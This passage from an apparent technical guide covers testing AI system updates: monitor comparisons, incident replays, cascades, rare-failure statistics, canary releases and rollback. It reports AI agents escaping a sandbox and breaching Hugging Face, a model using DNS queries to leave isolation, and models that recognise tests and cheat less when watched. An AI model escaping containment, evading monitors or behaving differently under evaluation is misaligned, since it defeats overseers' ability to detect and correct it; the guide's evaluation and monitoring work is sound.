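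A comparison of the old and new monitors depends heavily on where the test cases come from. If the team collected its harmful sessions from the old monitor's flags, the old monitor catches all of them, and the new one can at best match it. Customer complaints, staff reports, random samples and deliberate attacks provide fairer cases. The comparison favors the new monitor if the developers trained it on the old one's known misses and then test it on the same misses.

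The prompt for a language-model monitor may work better with one model than with another. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on its sister models Terra and Luna, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in Spanish. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the monitoring prompt for Sol. To find the best model, a team should tune the prompt for each candidate, using cases that it leaves out of the final test. If it plans to change only the model, it should test the new model with the existing prompt.

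### Replaying past traffic and incidents

In a replay, the team runs the new monitor on stored records of earlier sessions. They use ordinary traffic to estimate how many alarms to expect, and recorded incidents to check whether the monitor would have flagged them.

The replay has to give the monitor only what it would have had at the time. If the live monitor reads a session after every step, the team should feed it the record up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. If the monitor sees the whole session at once, it may treat a harmless-looking download at 10:00 as suspicious because of a break-in at 16:00. The stored record has to include the system prompt, the tool results and any text the software later trimmed. For an activation probe, the team can recompute the activations by running the stored text through the same model again.

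The recorded agent doesn't react to the new monitor. If that monitor would have stopped a session at step 12, steps 13 to 80 would never have happened, so flags on those steps have no value. An agent that noticed the monitor might also have chosen another method. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated sessions, where the agent can take steps that the recorded agent never took. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the simulator makes this possible by working from a snapshot of the repository and the recorded tool calls. A team could use this method to see what an agent does after the monitor blocks it. However, if the tool responses are inconsistent, the agent may realise that the environment is artificial and behave differently.

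Incident replays are also prone to hindsight bias, because developers often build a new monitor in response to an incident and already know what it has to catch. Holding some incidents back from the developers helps, if the company has had enough of them.

An alert in a replay also means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. A monitor that flagged 10% of sessions at random would have a 99.5% chance of raising at least one alert in an incident with 50 sessions (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

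### A shadow run on live traffic

During a shadow run, the old monitor stays in use while the new one processes the same live traffic and writes its flags to a log. The team learns whether the new monitor keeps up at the busiest hour, whether it receives every field, and how often it flags what customers are sending now. The run should last at least a week because weekend traffic may differ.

The old monitor can distort the comparison. If it blocks a session at step 5, the new monitor never reads step 6, where it might have raised a flag. The log then shows that only the old monitor caught the session, so the new one can look worse than it is. The team should count blocked sessions separately.

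The experiment also needs a rule for serious harm that only the new monitor flags. A person should review the most severe flags every day so that a stolen password, for example, isn't left in use just to avoid affecting the experiment.

A shadow run can't show how customers and attackers will react to a new monitor, because the monitor doesn't block anything yet. Once it does, some people will rephrase harmless requests, and others will look for wording that gets past it. The team can observe these reactions by following the shadow run with a canary release of the new monitor.

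### Labelling only the disagreements

Two good monitors agree on nearly everything, so labelling a random sample of traffic is an inefficient way to compare them. In a hypothetical shadow run, a company logs 1,000,000 items. The old monitor flags 10,000, the new one flags 9,000, and both flag 7,500. The team labels 250 of the items that only the old monitor flagged and 250 of those that only the new one flagged.

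| Flagged by | Items | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor only | 2,500 | 250 | 10 (4%) | 100 |
| New monitor only | 1,500 | 250 | 50 (20%) | 300 |
| Both | 7,500 | 0 | – | the same for both monitors |
| Neither | 988,500 | 0 | – | the same for both monitors |

A harmful item that both monitors flag adds one detection to each total, and one that neither flags adds nothing to either. The difference between the monitors therefore depends only on the disagreements:

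gain = 1,500 × 0.20 − 2,500 × 0.04 = 300 − 100 = 200.

The new monitor makes about 200 more detections with 1,000 fewer flags, so it raises about 1,200 fewer false alarms. The team needed only 500 labels. A random sample of 500 items from the whole log would contain about two disagreements.

The standard error of the gain is

√(1,500² × 0.20 × 0.80/250 + 2,500² × 0.04 × 0.96/250) ≈ 49,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 300. The new monitor is almost certainly catching more, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

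Labelers shouldn't know which monitor flagged an item, and they should apply the company's own definition of harm, not either monitor's. They should also record how serious each item is. If the new monitor misses 100 working exploits that the old one caught, and catches 300 edited tests that the old one missed, it may be the worse choice.

The company could also keep both monitors and act on a flag from either. Compared with using the new monitor alone, that adds 2,500 flags and about 100 detections, or about 25 extra flags to review for each additional harmful item caught. This may be worthwhile for exploits but probably not for edited tests.

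### Harm that neither monitor flags

The gain of 200 doesn't measure how many harmful items both monitors miss. If 60% of the 7,500 shared flags are correct, the two monitors together found 4,500 + 300 + 100 = 4,900 harmful items, and the new one caught 4,800 of them, or 98%. But if one in every 1,000 unflagged items is also harmful, there are nearly 990 more, and the new monitor's recall is only 82%. Shared blind spots like this are likely if developers trained both monitors on similar examples.

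Neither set of disagreements contains these items. To estimate how many there are, the team has to label a large random sample of unflagged traffic. If it labels 3,000 items and finds none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which still allows for nearly 990 missed items.

A slower, more capable reviewer can do the first pass, although it may miss the same things the monitors miss. The team can also draw more of the sample from items that scored just below the threshold, where harm is more likely, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The sample still needs some of the lowest-scoring items, because a monitor may give a very low score to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

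### Thresholds and categories between versions

A score of 60 from the new monitor may not mean the same as a 60 from the old one, so the team has to set a new threshold at each release, just as it does for a probe after a model update. Otherwise, managers might mistake a jump in the alarm rate for a surge in misuse.

The team can choose T so that each version flags the same share of a stored set of harmless sessions. Using the same set each time makes versions comparable over the years, but the set gradually stops resembling current traffic, so the team should also check what share of recent sessions each version flags.

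Even with a carefully chosen threshold, the overall alarm rate may change between versions. In the shadow run above, the old monitor flagged 1.0% of traffic and the new one flagged 0.9% of the same traffic. If the new monitor flags 1.1% a month after the switch, the alarm rate has risen by 22% from the new monitor's baseline, though comparing it with the old monitor's rate would suggest a rise of only 10%. Without the shadow run, nobody could separate the effect of a change in traffic from the effect of changing the monitor.

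Other teams may also use the scores, like the fraud team that reviewed every account with a score of 60 or more. The monitor's owners could publish each score as a percentile of the harmless set, so that 99 means "higher than 99% of harmless sessions" in every version. The fraud team's workload would then stay roughly the same, though its rule might still catch more or less fraud than before.

The meaning of a monitor's category codes can change too. Llama Guard is Meta's family of language models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe and give a code for the kind of harm. According to Meta's model cards, S10 means suicide and self-harm in Llama Guard 2 but hate in Llama Guard 3, where suicide and self-harm moved to S11. A format check would not catch this change, because S10 is a valid code in both versions. A product that displays a crisis helpline whenever it receives S10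 would, after the upgrade, show it to people writing hate speech and not to people at risk.

New categories also make totals hard to compare. Version 3 added defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse, so it could flag more items than version 2 without being better at finding the older kinds of harm. The team should compare the versions on the categories they share, check whether the definitions of those categories have changed, and evaluate the new categories separately. It should also log the category's full name and the monitor's version, because a code such as S10 will be ambiguous later without them.

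### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap first filter reads everything and passes the suspicious part to a more expensive second filter. Replacing the first filter changes what the second one receives, so testing either filter alone isn't enough. In another invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 items are harmful, and only the first filter changes:

| | Old first filter | New first filter |
|---|---|---|
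| Items passed to the second filter | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful items among them | 900 | 950 |
| Harmful items the second filter flags | 810 | 765 |
| Harmless items the second filter flags | 982 | 762 |

The cascade catches 45 fewer harmful items with the new first filter, even though that filter looks clearly better on its own, passing on fewer items in total but more of the harmful ones. The old filter also passed on 800 of the 950 harmful items that now reach the second filter, which catches 90% of those 800, or 720. The other 150 are subtler, and the second filter catches only 45 of them because nobody trained it on such cases. If it were retrained on them, the new cascade might catch more harmful items than the old one.

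The second filter's false-positive rate also doubles, from 2% to 4% of the harmless items it receives, although nobody has changed that filter. The new first filter removes the easy harmless items and leaves the ones that are harder to judge. A team that watched only this rate might look for the cause in the second filter instead of the first.

Old logs are misleading when the first filter changes, because they contain second-filter scores only for items the old first filter escalated. If a script treats a missing score as "not flagged", the new cascade appears to miss all the newly escalated items. The team has to rerun both filters on the original text or activations.

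Anthropic changed both the structure and the inputs of its classifiers between generations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a system with separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The system raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Its successor, the cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, reads each output together with the input that led to it, because an output can look harmless on its own. They report that the cascade needs a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange this way.

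Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, while the cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic in its shadow run, or 500 per million. That looks like a large improvement for ordinary users, but the comparison is only approximate because an increase in refusals is not the same measure as a share of traffic flagged, and the figures come from different periods. The fortyfold saving is relative to that single classifier, not the 2025 system.

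The compute saved depends on how much traffic the first filter passes on. If the first filter uses c₁ compute per item and passes a share e to a second filter that uses c₂ per item, the average compute per item is c₁ + e·c₂. In Anthropic's cascade, e is about 5.5%, so a new probe that passed on 11% would double the second classifier's compute use.

### OpenAI's monitoring system and its replay

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a cascade with four layers that watches the company's own agents for behaviour such as deception and unauthorised access. These are the layers, as NDTV Profit and Diario TI report them:

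| Layer | What runs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's activations |
| 1 | A reviewer based on a language model | The recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent that can run code in isolation | The agent's wider history and the purpose of its task |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | Network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation |

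OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. It also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to layer 1, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Each bad session found in that sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged traffic. This makes the sample useful for measuring what the probes miss, but it can't reliably stop bad sessions because each has only a 5% chance of being selected. There would have to be 14 bad sessions before the sample was more likely than not to include at least one. If the layer 1 reviewer has the same blind spot as the probes, it will miss a bad session even when the session is selected.

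Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced models' training runs skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. A new probe therefore wouldn't affect them, but a new reviewer would affect everything that reaches layer 1.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying an incident from July 2026, when its agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The real response was much slower. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the attack's peak to 11–13 July. An internal tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible.

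OpenAI acknowledges that it had no misalignment monitors running in those evaluations, Diario TI reports. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better the new monitors are than the old ones. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI argued that guardrails it used in production would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, much of the benefit may come from covering more traffic. Replaying the July version of the monitors on the same records would help separate that effect from improvements in the monitors themselves.

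The company believes the warning would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents before they reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A replay can't test this, because the recorded agents carried on exactly as they had in July and nobody had to respond. The real agents coordinated through an improvised message board, so if responders had stopped some of them, the others might have changed their methods.

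People may also fail to act on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach, and that a security tool had raised an alert as early as 27 June.

False alarms also limit the response. Under the October arrangements, only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page people only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off. The July incident began in an evaluation, and its peak started on a Saturday. If an evaluation raised an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday and work resumed at 9 a.m. on Monday, the alert would wait 63 hours, more than twice the 30-hour lead in the replay. Some critical alerts pause the workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses it if nobody dismisses a critical alert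 within 30 minutes.

Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, but they examined the version in place up to 21 July, not the later changes. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

A case from September is better evidence than the replay, because the agent was live and people had to respond. A model in a training run used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to get out of an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning. But this was a single success, and it happened in the only kind of work that has around-the-clock paging.

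These results also apply only to internal use. The version that monitors customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, but it can alert business customers' own security teams. The coding assistant's company would have to measure its own response time if it relied on this version.

Tests with live agents avoid the main weakness of a replay because the agents can react when something stops them. OpenAI uses auditor agents that modify tasks to provoke misbehaviour and adapt when an attempt fails. It says the misbehaviour they provoke also lets it test whether its safeguards detect and contain such behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape its research sandboxes. For the coding assistant, the team could do this on a small scale by running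 the new monitor in a disposable copy of the system, instructing an agent to get a forbidden edit into the repository, and letting it keep trying after each block. The team should also send one of the resulting alerts to the person on duty without warning and time the response.

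## What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the coding assistant's team runs model B on 3,000 harmless tasks, and the model never deletes a file it should have kept. That is good evidence about similar tasks, but the released assistant will handle millions of requests.

### Failures too rare to appear

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

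(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers send 10 million similar requests a day, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs about a model's failure rate. Suppose they think the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. A set of 520 prompts produces no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so a clean result should lower the probability they assign to the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to about 7%. A test of this size is therefore useful for common failures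 but provides very little evidence about very rare ones.

The rule also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials were 30 tasks with 100 runs each, and every run of a task came out the same way, the effective n would be 30 and the limit about 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about published safety results, some of which count repeated attempts at one task as separate trials. It adds that readers can't convert a reported 0% into a limit without knowing the number of trials.

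Running more trials soon becomes too expensive, so researchers have tried to learn more from each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour in 100 tries may still produce it once in 10,000. They found that the highest elicitation probability, p, grows predictably with the number of prompts: each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by roughly the same factor. In an invented example, if p is 0.0006% among 100 prompts and 0.012% among 1,000, the factor is 0.75 and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is about 0.6%.

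In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But each forecast extrapolates from only the ten highest values in the test and assumes that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts.

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a harmful reply to one prompt at a time. The researcher samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for how much more likely that version is to write them. If 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. For rarer failures, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating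 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators can be biased or return zero. The unsafe version may also never fail in the way the original does.

### Failures of a new kind

These methods all require someone to name the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. A classic estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 40 kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will bring a new one is about 2%.

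A team that checks every day how likely it is to see a new kind of failure, and stops as soon as the estimate looks low, will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. One method avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit that stays valid whenever the team stops. In a test on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions with 538 identified kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. Using an automated grader reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

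A 10% chance per session is still high, and the figure doesn't distinguish trivial new failures from catastrophic ones. The method also requires test sessions drawn from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way. If the company adds a repository tool, it can't use its old sessions to estimate how often that tool will fail in a new way.

### Combinations of versions

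Suppose the company supports 4 model versions, 3 scaffolds and 5 monitors. These combine into 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 different systems. If each takes a day to test, testing them all takes two months, and another version will be released before the team finishes.

A pairwise test plan covers every pair of versions at least once. There are 47 pairs (12 of model and scaffold, 20 of model and monitor, and 15 of scaffold and monitor). Each test covers three pairs, and the following plan covers all 47 in only 20 tests. Each cell gives the scaffold to use with that model and monitor.

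| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 | Monitor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

No plan can use fewer than 20 tests, because each test covers only one of the 20 pairs of model and monitor. The plan avoids more tests as the number of parts grows. If the company also has two versions of its serving software, there are 120 systems, but 20 tests can still cover every pair.

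The plan skips 40 of the 60 systems, so it can miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions run together. Suppose model B puts its intentions at the start of a long chain of reasoning, scaffold 2 keeps only the end of any long text, and only monitor 5 depends on the reasoning. The plan tests B with scaffold 2, B with monitor 5, and scaffold 2 with monitor 5, but never all three together. The team can add a test for any such combination it thinks of, using its dependency table as a guide.

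It should also fully test any system it is about to release, regardless of the pairwise plan. That plan is for the other combinations, which may run during a gradual release or after a rollback. The simplest remedy is to retire old versions. Retiring one old model and two old monitors would reduce the number of systems from 60 to 27.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are even less informative if the model behaves differently during them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about testing during a task unprompted.

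Standard tests may be especially easy for a model to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from various standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

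Recognition can make two versions look different when their behaviour with customers is the same. Let r be the share of test sessions that a model recognises, m₁ its misbehaviour rate in those, and m₀ its rate in the others. The test measures

r·m₁ + (1 − r)·m₀.

Suppose both versions of the assistant misbehave in 5% of the sessions they take to be real and in 1% of those they recognise as tests. If version A recognises 30% of the test sessions and version B recognises 80%, their measured misbehaviour rates will be 3.8% and 1.8%. The team would conclude that B misbehaves less than half as often as A, although customers would see no difference.

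An informal experiment suggests that this can happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of one test saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the versions therefore grew from 23 to 46 percentage points. The results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

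Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly comparable real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but 22.8% of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions. A team therefore can't correct its results by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

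Developers sometimes publish how often a model recognizes a test without reporting how this affects its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report in its system card whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

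Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can have little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

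The coding assistant's team could run both versions with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the line changes B's behaviour much more than A's, the comparison between them isn't reliable. If it changes neither, the team has some reassurance, though a model may behave differently when it is told about a test than when it infers one itself.

The best remedy so far is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) presented a way to do this called deployment simulation. The new model writes the next reply in past conversations, as Astra later did with past coding tasks. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as of real ones.

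Williams and colleagues then checked the forecasts against what happened after release. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 changes, while a set of difficult prompts predicted 7. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was on using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

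Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Better engineering could remove some of these differences, but the simulation would still rely on old conversations, so it can't show what customers will ask of a more capable model. The rule of three also applies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

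### Systems that keep learning

All the checks so far rely on the weights staying fixed after the test. In continual learning, a model updates its weights while people use it, so there is no release to check. An assistant that saves notes or looks up documents is different because a team can delete a bad note.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the model learns that complying usually satisfies them, it may gradually stop refusing requests for malware, without anyone attacking it. According to the article, learning of this kind had not yet reached leading models on a large scale.

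The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, requiring a new evaluation when it drifts too far, and logging what it learns. For the coding assistant, the team could freeze a copy every night, run the refusal and monitor tests on it, and switch off learning if the copy failed. The team should compare each copy with the version it originally approved, so that small nightly losses don't add up unnoticed.

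With a nightly test, customers can be using untested weights for up to a day. If the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each night, it will also interrupt learning for no reason about 18 times a year. The test sessions have to stay out of the data the system learns from.

A stricter policy is to collect the feedback, train on it separately and release the result once a week, after all the usual checks. The assistant would learn more slowly, but every customer would use a version that had passed those checks. This seems the better choice for any system that relies on trained refusals or an activation probe, since both depend directly on the weights.

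### What a proof can add

A test covers a sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set. Differential verification tries to prove that two neural networks, f and f′, never differ by more than a small amount ε on a set X:

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

ReluDiff, an early method from 2020, tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer instead of bounding each network separately. Suppose a neuron computes 2x in the old network and 2.1x in the new one, and x lies between 0 and 10. Bounding the outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 20 and 0 to 21, which would allow the new output to be as much as 20 lower or 21 higher than the old one. Tracking the difference gives 0.1x, which is at most 1.

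*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the simpler case of two identical copies of a network. This kind of analysis proves that the difference between them is exactly zero, while bounding the copies separately leaves a gap that grows with each layer. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that the method gives tighter bounds when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights. Fine-tuned and quantized models often meet that condition, but a model from another developer usually doesn't.

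Incremental verification makes it faster to prove a property of an updated network, but only if someone has already proved that property for the old one. Many proofs divide the inputs into cases, such as whether a certain neuron is active, and keep dividing until each case is easy to prove. Ugare and colleagues showed in 2023 that a verifier can reuse the old proof's cases and check whether each still holds for the new weights. If most do, only the rest need more work.

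Recent tools are still being tested on small networks. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SABRE, a tool for the closely related task of proving that one network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. When a bound is too loose, SABRE splits the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. They tested it on 817 problems, using networks that recognise digits, small photographs and traffic signs or advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The aircraft networks have only 300 hidden neurons each. Any property SABRE proves does hold, but it may fail to prove some that are true.

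Language models have billions of weights, and the bounds usually get looser at every layer. If the bound on the difference doubled at each layer, it would be more than four billion times larger after 32 layers. The team would also have to define X, the set of inputs. An image verifier can use all images within a small distance of a given one, but nobody can write down the set of all harmful requests.

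Even a successful proof might say little about behaviour. Suppose somebody proved that an update never changes the probability of any set of possible next tokens by more than ε. Over a reply of L tokens, the probability of a given behaviour could then change by as much as

1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ.

With ε = 0.1% and L = 1,000, the limit is 63 percentage points, far too high for any safety requirement. Lowering it to 0.1 points would require ε = 0.0001%.

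The proof also has to apply to the software that will run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that a property proved for a network with exact arithmetic may fail in the deployed version because of rounding and the environment it runs in. Anthropic's token-selection bug was a fault of this kind, and no proof about the weights alone would have ruled it out.

### A bound for the activation probe

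A proof about a linear probe is much easier, because an update that moves a prompt's activations by d changes the score only by w · d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

|w · d| ≤ ‖w‖‖d‖.

If no prompt's activations move by more than δ, no score changes by more than ‖w‖δ. Every prompt whose score was more than ‖w‖δ from the threshold T therefore keeps its verdict. If the probe standardises its input, the team has to measure d after that step.

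The harmless prompts used earlier had scores averaging −4.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and T is 0.65. If ‖w‖ is 0.5 and δ is 2, no score can change by more than 1, so prompts that scored below −0.35 will stay unflagged and those above 1.65 will stay flagged. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the new false-positive rate must be between 0.2% and 3.4%. The requirement was 0.5% to 2%, so this range doesn't show whether the probe still meets it. With δ = 1, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.9%, and the probe would meet the false-positive part of its requirement without another test.

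Finding δ is difficult. If the team runs 10,000 prompts through both models and the largest movement is 2, the next prompt could still produce a movement of 20. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 prompts from the same source would produce a movement larger than any it measured. An attacker would look for one of those exceptions. A bound for all prompts would require differential verification of every layer up to the one the probe reads.

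The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that the activations move straight along w. Shire and Kim measured a cosine of about 0.04 after safety fine-tuning, so the bound would have been about 25 times the actual change in the average score.

A full proof is possible if the team replaces only the probe. Many models rescale their activations to a length of at most some number R. If the old and new probes read activations of that kind and have the same b, their scores differ by at most ‖w − w′‖R on any prompt. With R = 60 and ‖w − w′‖ = 0.005, no score can change by more than 0.3 (apart from rounding). This shows only that the new probe behaves like the old one, so the new probe will also miss nearly everything the old one missed.

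### Canary release

A canary release limits the damage from failures that tests and proofs have missed. If the assistant gets 10 million requests a day, sending 1% of them to model B for one day gives 100,000 requests. Suppose B fails seriously once in 50,000. The chance of at least one failure in the canary is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%.

The canary would produce about two failures, compared with 200 a day after a full release, but it helps only if the team learns of them. A monitor that catches 80% of such failures has about an 80% chance of catching at least one. If the team relies on complaints instead, and customers report one failure in 20, the chance of hearing about at least one is only about 10%.

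The rule for stopping depends on how serious the failure is. For something as serious as a leaked password, one confirmed case should be enough. A version that fails this way once in a million requests would then trigger the rule in about 10% of canaries of this size, which is acceptable. For milder failures, the team has to compare rates, which takes much more traffic. If the old version fails once in 100,000 requests and the new one twice as often, the team needs roughly 1.8 million requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which takes 18 days if the new version gets 1% of traffic.

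The team should pick the canary's customers at random, since volunteers may be unusually skilled or forgiving. It should compare them with customers who use the old version on the same days. Even so, a canary will miss harm that develops slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. Attackers may also wait until everyone has the new version.

The canary also puts the people in it at risk. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the team is trying to forecast. The coding assistant's team can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve every write to a repository during the canary. The team can then see what the assistant tries to do, but not whether customers will remain safe once it can write without approval.

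### What rollback cannot undo

Every hour of delay in rolling back a full release would allow about eight more of those failures. If the company keeps model A running on a few spare servers, it can start moving customers back within minutes. It should practise the switch in advance, including restoring the prompt, probe and threshold stored with A.

Rollback changes what the system will do next, but many effects of the new version remain:

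| Effect of the new version | What the team can still do |
|---|---|
| It sent an email or made a payment | Apologise, or ask for the money back |
| It revealed a password | Replace the password and check who has used it |
| It revealed private data | Warn the people affected, since nobody can make the data secret again |
| It deleted files | Restore a backup, if one exists |
| It wrote faulty code that customers have released | Tell them which edits it made |
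| It saved misleading notes in the assistant's memory | Delete the notes, if each carries a version number |
| It gave dangerous advice that somebody followed | Very little |

Most useful responses depend on something the team set up before the release, such as a backup or a version number on each note. For actions with no good response, a delay is better protection. The assistant could hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes and mark files for deletion a week before removing them. This gives a monitor or a person time to stop the action, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the failure before the delay ends.

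Some changes can't be undone. If a company converts its stored data to a new format and discards the original, the previous model may be unable to read the converted data. A company that publishes a model's weights can first try the model on a small share of its own traffic, but after publication it can't recall downloaded copies, stop a rollout or force anyone to return to the previous version.

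## When rules require a new check and what auditors can confirm

The coding assistant's company can decide for itself which changes to test. Developers of the largest models have less freedom, because California, New York and the European Union all require a new assessment or report after some changes. Changes that leave the weights alone are where these rules differ most:

| Rules | Legal state | What triggers a new assessment or report | New scaffolding | New monitor |
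|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | in force since 1 January 2026 | deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | probably not by itself | probably not by itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | the same | probably not by itself | probably not by itself |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | good reason to doubt that the model's risks are still acceptable | yes, if it materially changes the risk | yes, if the earlier assessment relied on the old one |

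### California and New York

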